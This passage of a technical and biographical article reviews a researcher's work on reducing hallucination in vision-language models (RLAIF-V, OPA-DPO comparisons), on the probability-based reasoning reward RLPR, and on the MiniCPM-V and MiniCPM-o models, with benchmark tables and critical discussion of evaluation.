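Splitting answers into claims greatly improved both the preference pairs and the model trained on them. When Yu and colleagues had the labeler give each answer a single overall grade instead, human judges agreed with 66.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% with splitting. After training on the overall grades, LLaVA 1.5 still hallucinated in 53.1% of Object HalBench answers, almost as often as before, compared with 20.6% with splitting. Human judges agreed with 92.3% of the pairs in an existing dataset of GPT-4V's judgements, and training on that dataset gave a hallucination rate of 37.9%.

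The agreement figures are less precise than they look. A pair counted as correct if the judges thought its two answers equally good, so even random pairs would have scored above 50%. The figures for Yu's method and its variants are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a small sample. The hallucination rates are better evidence. *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Yu co-authored, later found a similar gap. After LLaVA 1.5 was trained on 8,000 pairs, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 25.5% if the labeler had ranked whole answers and 9.7% if it had ranked them claim by claim.

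Splitting responses made them easier to judge, but the labeler's strength still mattered. When the weaker OmniLMM replaced LLaVA-NeXT as the labeler, agreement fell to 90.0% and the hallucination rate rose from 20.6% to 33.0%.

Another experiment compared the new feedback with RLHF-V's human corrections, using the same prompts. LLaVA 1.5 hallucinated in 28.5% of Object HalBench answers after training on the corrections, but in only 10.1% after training on pairs of its own answers judged by LLaVA-NeXT. Yu and colleagues then kept the rejected answers but replaced the preferred ones with the human-corrected text. The rate rose to 25.7%, even though the corrected answers were better. They suspect that mixing the two sources brought back differences in style, which the model learned instead of accuracy.

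A mismatch between models may also explain why the human corrections worked poorly. None of the answers in the RLHF-V dataset came from LLaVA 1.5 7B. Muffin generated 38.7% of them and the original LLaVA 28.8%. Yu and colleagues compared the models' scores on the eight question types of MMHal-Bench and found that LLaVA 1.5's scores had almost no correlation with those of Muffin or the original LLaVA. Their correlation with OmniLMM's scores was 0.81. These correlations are rough because each model has only eight scores, but they fit the training results.

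### A model's own answers or someone else's

Yang and colleagues had argued that DPO works poorly on text a model would almost never write, so they see RLAIF-V's use of the model's own answers as a strength. They call an answer on-policy if the starting model gives it more than a tiny probability. Of the seven earlier methods they compared, only RLAIF-V used on-policy answers for both answers in a pair.

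They also identified a weakness. If the model makes the same mistake every time it answers, the mistake appears in both halves of each pair and training does little to remove it. In the clock example, the pair teaches the model about the time but not about the bus. Yang and colleagues think this is why RLAIF-V needs so much data and several rounds. They compared it on LLaVA 1.5 7B with OPA-DPO, their own method of learning from GPT-4V's corrections:

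| Test (figures in %) | LLaVA 1.5 | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with hallucinations | 55.7 | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| AMBER, answers with hallucinations | 34.7 | 16.2 | 11.6 |
| AMBER, share of objects mentioned | 51.6 | 50.4 | 47.9 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucinations | 61 | 38 | 45 |
| POPE, accuracy on yes/no questions | 84.9 | 81.6 | 82.6 |

Neither OPA-DPO nor RLAIF-V is clearly better. OPA-DPO hallucinated less in long descriptions but mentioned fewer objects, and RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench. OPA-DPO used 4,800 examples and RLAIF-V used 16,000, but the 4,800 came from the RLAIF-V dataset, and Yang and colleagues used its preferred answers as reference answers. The 4,800 figure therefore leaves out the work of producing and checking those answers.

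Yu had already helped to develop a way around the problem of shared mistakes, described in a paper by He and colleagues that was first posted two months before Yang's. The method breaks answers into topics and asks the model about each one separately, for example what time the clock shows. A false claim that appears in every full description may disappear when the model answers a direct question. The labeler scores the alternatives, and the model combines the best into a preferred answer and the worst into a rejected one. Later in training, the rejected answers contain errors that are harder to spot.

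This lowered LLaVA 1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 3.4%, compared with 8.5% for RLAIF-V in the same table. Its overall win rate on RefoMB was 32.3%, against RLAIF-V's 20.7%, and the two were about equal on MMHal-Bench. He and his colleagues also say their method is more efficient, because it creates 20,000 pairs once, while RLAIF-V generates 22,000 in each of four rounds. The RLAIF-V paper describes only 4,000 prompts a round, so the difference may be smaller than they suggest.

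Other results suggest that the answers need not come from the model being trained. OmniLMM's first-round data also reduced hallucination in LLaVA 1.5 and two early MiniCPM-V models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, RLAIF-V's data reduced InternVL2-8B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 18.4% to 7.3%. Whether the models have similar weaknesses may matter more than which model wrote the answers, as OmniLMM's correlation with LLaVA 1.5 would suggest.

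The InternVL team also found an easier way to produce rejected answers. They had the model continue part of a good answer without seeing the image, so that it had to guess. When these replaced RLAIF-V's rejected answers, the rate was about the same, at 7.6%. The experiment doesn't show that checking answers claim by claim is unnecessary, because the preferred answers still came from RLAIF-V, whose labeler had checked them that way.

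More recent work supports the preference for a model's own wording. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of corrections to 200 LLaVA 1.5 descriptions that contained errors, one written by GPT-4V and the other by LLaVA 1.5 after it was told what was wrong. LLaVA 1.5 gave GPT-4V's text a much lower probability than its original answers, but gave its own corrections about the same probability as those answers. Training on 5,200 pairs with self-written corrections cut its hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 51.4% to 12.2%. LLaVA 1.5 supplied only the wording of these corrections, while object detectors and two much larger Qwen models found the errors.

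### Does the method reward saying less?

RLAIF-V's score subtracts a point for each error and gives no credit for correct details. An answer with ten claims, two of them false, therefore scores lower than an answer with three claims, one of them false. Yu and colleagues also tried scoring by the share of false claims, which would reverse that order. Human agreement with the preference pairs fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the share of MHumanEval answers in which the trained model hallucinated rose from 41.8% to 53.4%. These results support counting errors if the aim is to reduce them. But the hallucination rates in MHumanEval and Object HalBench don't measure what an answer leaves out, so these tests could not reveal any loss of correct detail.

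The paper's safeguards are a length limit on the training pairs and division by length when the model ranks its own answers. Both control the number of words, but an answer can mention fewer things without getting shorter, and independent tests suggest that this happened.

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, compared the public RLAIF-V 7B model with LLaVA 1.5 on 500 COCO photographs. Of the objects RLAIF-V mentioned, 3.4% were false, compared with 14.4% for LLaVA 1.5. RLAIF-V's descriptions were slightly longer (93.4 words against 89.7), but they named fewer kinds of object (2.2 on average against 3.2) and included a smaller share of the labelled objects in the pictures (68.4% against 80.5%).

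Lee tested how much of the improvement came from naming fewer objects by making LLaVA 1.5 stop writing earlier, until it named as few of the real objects as RLAIF-V did. Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description, so this alone lowered the share of false mentions to about 7.6%. Early stopping reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement without any training. On AMBER it reproduced only 20%, because RLAIF-V had lost less than two points of coverage there, much as in Yang's test. Of the four preference-trained models Lee studied, RLAIF-V kept the largest improvement after this adjustment.

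When Lee made RLAIF-V write more, it recovered only 2% of the lost object coverage and mostly repeated objects it had already named. RLAIF-V had also become less likely to answer "yes". Its accuracy on POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, fell by 3.4 to 5.6 points. Lee got nearly the same accuracy from LLaVA 1.5 by making it answer "yes" as rarely as RLAIF-V. On MMStar, where Yu and colleagues had reported a gain of 2.1 points, Lee found no significant change.

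Other methods that reduce hallucination also lower coverage, the share of real objects a model mentions. The model from Lim and colleagues mentioned 40.8% of the objects on AMBER, down from 50.5%, even though their procedure adds missing details to the corrected answers. *CHiP* (2025), another form of preference training, reports lower coverage at a similar answer length. A manual check found that the model tended to leave out objects it was uncertain about. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) examines six methods that change how a model chooses its words without retraining it. The methods with fewer hallucinations usually found fewer real objects too.

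RLAIF-V's caution did not make it less helpful on every test. In tests by He and colleagues, it scored 64.9 on LLaVA-Bench, which grades open-ended answers, compared with 59.7 for LLaVA 1.5 and 51.4 for RLHF-V. Lee also tried to restore the missing objects by adding those that LLaVA 1.5 had named with high confidence when describing the same picture. On a fresh set of photographs, this brought RLAIF-V's coverage to 79.2%, close to LLaVA 1.5's 80.1%. With these additions, 21.6% of the objects were false, counting each kind of object once per description, compared with 26.9% for LLaVA 1.5. Without them, RLAIF-V's rate of false objects on the first 500 photographs was 7.4%.

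## MiniCPM models, reinforcement learning and present role, 2024 to 2026

OpenBMB was already using RLAIF-V in its own models when most of these tests appeared. In April 2024, about a month before the RLAIF-V paper, it released MiniCPM-V 2.0, an open model with 2 billion parameters whose last training stage was RLAIF-V. It released an 8-billion-parameter model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, in May.

### RLAIF-V in the first MiniCPM-V models

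*Efficient GPT-4V level multimodal large language model for deployment on edge devices* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes both models and their predecessor, MiniCPM-V 1.0, which did not have this stage. The article appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2025, with Yu as the second of 24 authors. Several of Yu's earlier projects contributed to the models. The instruction data included UniMM-Chat, and the team used the approach from VisCPM to extend the 8-billion-parameter model from English and Chinese to more than 30 languages.

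For the RLAIF-V stage, the model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and Llama-3 8B, a text-only model from Meta, split them into claims. OmniLMM labeled the claims for MiniCPM-V 2.0, and LLaVA-NeXT labeled them for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The team then trained on 6,000 preference pairs from 3,000 images, a much smaller dataset than the one in the RLAIF-V paper.

MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 hallucinated less than the November 2023 version of GPT-4V on Object HalBench and had a higher average on OpenCompass, a collection of general tests. Yao and colleagues credit RLAIF-V and RLHF-V for the low hallucination rate, but they do not compare the model before and after training with these methods. Their experiments with parts of the design removed concern image resolution and multi-stage training, and none measures hallucination. The RLAIF-V paper offers better evidence, showing that feedback from OmniLMM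 reduced hallucination in two early MiniCPM-V models.

Preference training suits a model that runs on a phone because it adds no computation when the model writes an answer. Generating 32 answers and choosing the best, as RLAIF-V 7B did in some tests, would be far too slow on a phone. The team cut the memory use of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 from 16–17 GB to about 5 GB by storing its weights less precisely, but the model still produced only 1.3 tokens a second on a Xiaomi 14 Pro. Further software changes raised this to 8.2 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

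### RLPR: rewarding reasoning without a checker

In 2025 Yu also worked on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In the usual approach, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer against a known correct one. Training rewards correct answers, which makes the reasoning that led to them more likely.

Yu was one of eleven core contributors to *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PRIME, a method that rewards every token of a solution while checking only the final result. PRIME calculates the token rewards from the same kind of log-probability ratio that DPO uses. After 240 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and coding tests, compared with 36.9 when only final results were rewarded.

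PRIME still needed a program to check the results. Such programs work well for numbers and computer code but often fail on answers in ordinary language. For example, a simple checker might reject "3.2 m/s" because the reference answer is "3.2 metres per second". Some teams train a second model as the checker, which takes a lot of labelled data and more computation.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, did without a checker. Yu led the project, which dealt with text-only models. After the model has written its reasoning and answer, the method removes the answer and puts the reference answer in its place. The model then processes this text once, which shows how probable it finds each token of the reference answer after that reasoning. The reward is the average of these probabilities:

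$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y^*|} p_i$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference answer, $|y^*|$ its number of tokens and $p_i$ the probability of its $i$-th token. If the reasoning leads towards the reference answer, the probabilities are high, even if the model would have worded the answer a little differently.

A single unexpected word has too much influence if the probabilities are multiplied to give the probability of the whole answer, rather than averaged. Yu and colleagues give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large (0.0063 to 0.0315), while the average barely changes (0.537 to 0.550).

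### The correction for bias

Some reference answers are easy to guess from the question, so they get a high probability however poor the reasoning is. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues also measure the average probability $r'$ of the reference answer when the model has done no reasoning at all. The final reward is the improvement, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{r} = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; r - r')\bigr)$$

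Suppose the reference answer has an average probability of 0.6 without reasoning. Reasoning that raises it to 0.8 gets a reward of 0.2, while reasoning that lowers it to 0.5 gets 0 instead of −0.1.

The paper attributes the benefit to removing effects that come from the question and the reference answer, but this may not be the whole explanation. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, scores each attempt at a question relative to the other attempts at that question. Because $r'$ is the same for all of them, subtracting it does not change these relative scores. With GRPO, any benefit would have to come from the lower limit, which gives all reasoning that fails to help the same minimum reward.

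A second refinement drops questions on which all the model's attempts earn about the same reward, since these are probably too easy or too hard to teach it much. The cut-off changes with the average spread of rewards during training.

### What RLPR achieved

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 77,000 questions from many subjects other than mathematics. They tested it on four general reasoning benchmarks, including TheoremQA, and three mathematics benchmarks, including Minerva. The table gives accuracy in percent.

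| Training | What checks the answers | TheoremQA | Minerva | Average, general | Average, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | 41.4 | 37.6 | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Rule-based reward | A program | 52.2 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| General Reasoner | A trained model | 52.1 | 51.7 | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | Nothing | 47.6 | 49.0 | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RLPR | Nothing | 55.4 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 53.6 |

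RLPR raised the general average by 11.2 points. Training on the same questions with a rule-based checker raised it by 9.8 points, so the new reward added 1.4. It added the same amount with Google's Gemma2 2B and 4.1 points with Meta's Llama3.1 8B. These gains are modest, but RLPR achieved them without a checker. It also improved mathematics scores, although its training data contained no mathematics questions.

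RLPR's accuracy depended heavily on the details of its reward. When the reward used the probability of the whole answer instead of the average, accuracy fell to 33.5% on TheoremQA and 34.2% on Minerva, below the untrained model. VeriFree also uses the whole answer's probability, but limits the problem by using only reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. Without the correction for bias, RLPR scored 52.7% and 54.1%, about the same as the rule-based program it otherwise beat.

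Yu and colleagues also tested the rewards directly by measuring how often each ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. They used 100 questions, half of them mathematical, and had people mark eight answers to each. On general questions, the rule-based program scored 0.61 and General Reasoner's checking model 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The probability reward did better than both, even when it came from a model with half a billion parameters. On mathematics questions, the program already scored 0.95. Adding the probability reward to it during training on mathematics questions raised accuracy from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA but lowered it from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva.

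RLPR still needs a reference answer for every question, so it cannot replace RLAIF-V for open-ended image descriptions, which have no single correct answer. It also does not check the reasoning, so it does not penalize a false statement there if the reference answer still becomes more probable.

### MiniCPM-V 4.5

Three months later, RLPR and RLAIF-V were both used to train MiniCPM-V 4.5, a multimodal model with 8 billion parameters. Yu is the first author of the report on it (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The model can answer briefly or reason at length first, depending on the prompt. Its main architectural change is a connector that compresses neighbouring video frames together, so that six frames take up 64 tokens, compared with 1,536 to 3,072 in most other models.

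The team first used RLAIF-V before reinforcement learning, while using worked examples to teach the model to reason at length. They used its claim-by-claim checking to judge whether each example was trustworthy.

Reinforcement learning followed, with GRPO and a reward made of four parts:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{rep}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tilde{R}_{\text{rm}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards correct answers. Rules check answers of a few tokens with 98% accuracy, and RLPR handles longer ones. $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards the required layout, and $R_{\text{rep}}$ discourages repetition. $\tilde{R}_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a separate reward model trained on human preferences and measures how an answer compares with others to the same prompt. In the long mode, this model scores only the final answer, because it scores long reasoning poorly and made training unstable when the team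 applied it to the whole text.

Yu and colleagues report that combining rules with RLPR gave clearly better OpenCompass scores than rules alone, and that the advantage grew as training continued. They also switched randomly between short and long reasoning during training. This gave an OpenCompass average of 77.1, about the same as training on long reasoning alone (77.0), and used 30% fewer tokens.

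None of the four rewards measures whether each statement about an image is true, so the team added an RLAIF-V stage with DPO, applying it for the first time to video as well as images. The table compares the resulting model with other open models. The first three columns show the percentage of answers or object mentions that contain hallucinations, so lower is better. HallusionBench consists of questions about misleading images, such as optical illusions and altered charts, and higher scores are better.

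| Model | Object HalBench, answers | Object HalBench, mentions | MMHal-Bench, answers | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 19.4 | 61.2 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 12.3 | 6.4 | 22.9 | 63.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | 11.3 | 6.5 | 24.3 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 13.7 | 7.7 | 31.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 17.0 | 8.9 | 38.2 | 54.6 |

MiniCPM-V 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rates on Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench, and Yu and colleagues credit the RLAIF-V stage. But they give no scores for the model without that stage, and MiniCPM-V 4.5 reasoned at length in these tests while the Qwen and InternVL models answered directly. The fairest comparison is with GLM-4.1V, which also reasons before answering. The gap between MiniCPM-V 4.5 and GLM-4.1V on MMHal-Bench is three or four of the 96 questions, and GLM-4.1V did better on HallusionBench.

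The model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was also about twice that of RLAIF-V 12B. A newer and generally stronger model does not necessarily hallucinate less in long descriptions. The rate may be higher because the model mentions more objects, but the published scores do not include coverage. The published video tests measure understanding rather than hallucination, so they do not show how well RLAIF-V reduced hallucination in video.

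### The 2026 models

*MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 9 billion parameters that can watch, listen and speak at the same time. It takes in new sound and images every second while it is talking, whereas earlier models waited for the user to finish before answering. It can also speak without being asked, for instance to give a reminder. Yu is the fourth author of the paper, which appeared in April.

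RLAIF-V was again the last step of training. For the accuracy reward, the team combined rules with a judge model instead of RLPR. They also added a reward for shorter answers, under which a wrong answer could not gain from being short. In a small experiment, this reward shortened the model's long reasoning by 35.3% and raised its average on seven tests, including HallusionBench, from 73.5 to 74.3. An earlier version of the idea, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortened the reasoning by 50.7% but lowered the average to 73.0.

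Without long reasoning, MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 63.2 on the hallucination benchmark HallusionBench, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (59.1) and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B (61.1). When all the models reasoned first, it scored 62.6, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash (63.5), GPT-5 (65.2) and Qwen3-VL 8B (65.4). On MMHal-Bench, 24.3% of its direct answers contained hallucinations, about the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash's (23.9%) and lower than Qwen3-VL 8B's (29.9%).

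Cui and colleagues also say that RLAIF-V training on still images reduced hallucination in live conversation. This would be useful, since live video is much harder to label than still images. However, their main test of live use compares the overall quality of sports commentaries and does not measure hallucination, so a lively commentary with an invented detail could still win.

*LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, May 2026) compared encoding a large image whole with cutting it into slices and encoding these separately alongside a small version of the whole image. Slices did better on average in all four main comparisons. *LLaVA-UHD v4* also compresses the image data after the encoder's sixth layer instead of at the end, so that later layers have less to process. This cut the encoder's computation by 55.8% and lowered average accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

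This work included HallusionBench among its eight tests, though hallucination was not its subject. Slicing raised the HallusionBench score by 0.6 to 7.0 points without preference training. Some wrong answers about images may therefore come from a poor view of the details, which better encoding can fix. HallusionBench also tests reasoning, so the result does not show that slicing would reduce invented objects in descriptions.

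Fang and colleagues also found that a simple connector, which merges neighbouring image patches, was more accurate than a query-based one in every comparison. MiniCPM-V 4.5 and MiniCPM-o 4.5 both use query-based connectors, as did most of the models Yu reviewed in 2023.

MiniCPM-V 4.6, also from May 2026, uses the encoding method from LLaVA-UHD v4. It is much smaller than the 4.5 models, with a language model of 0.8 billion parameters, and runs on iPhones, Android phones and Huawei's HarmonyOS. According to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V-4.6*, it performs about as well as Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5 2B on many tests, including HallusionBench. The same page lists RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and RLPR among the team's projects, but that does not show that the new model used them. The page recorded about 674,000 downloads in one month.

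### Present role

Yu was still at Tsinghua in May 2026, according to the affiliations in LLaVA-UHD v4, which separately lists two of his co-authors, Chongyi Wang and Wenshuo Ma, under ModelBest. RLPR also listed him at Tsinghua a year earlier.

He remained closely involved in the MiniCPM releases. According to Hugging Face, his account updated the files of MiniCPM-V 4.6 and MiniCPM-o 4.5 in May 2026, though access to OpenBMB's files does not mean that ModelBest employs him. In early June, his Hugging Face profile listed 14 papers, the newest of which was LLaVA-UHD v4.

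His exact position is unclear. The papers name his university but not his role there, and his CV lists no studies after his master's course. He could be a doctoral student or a member of staff.
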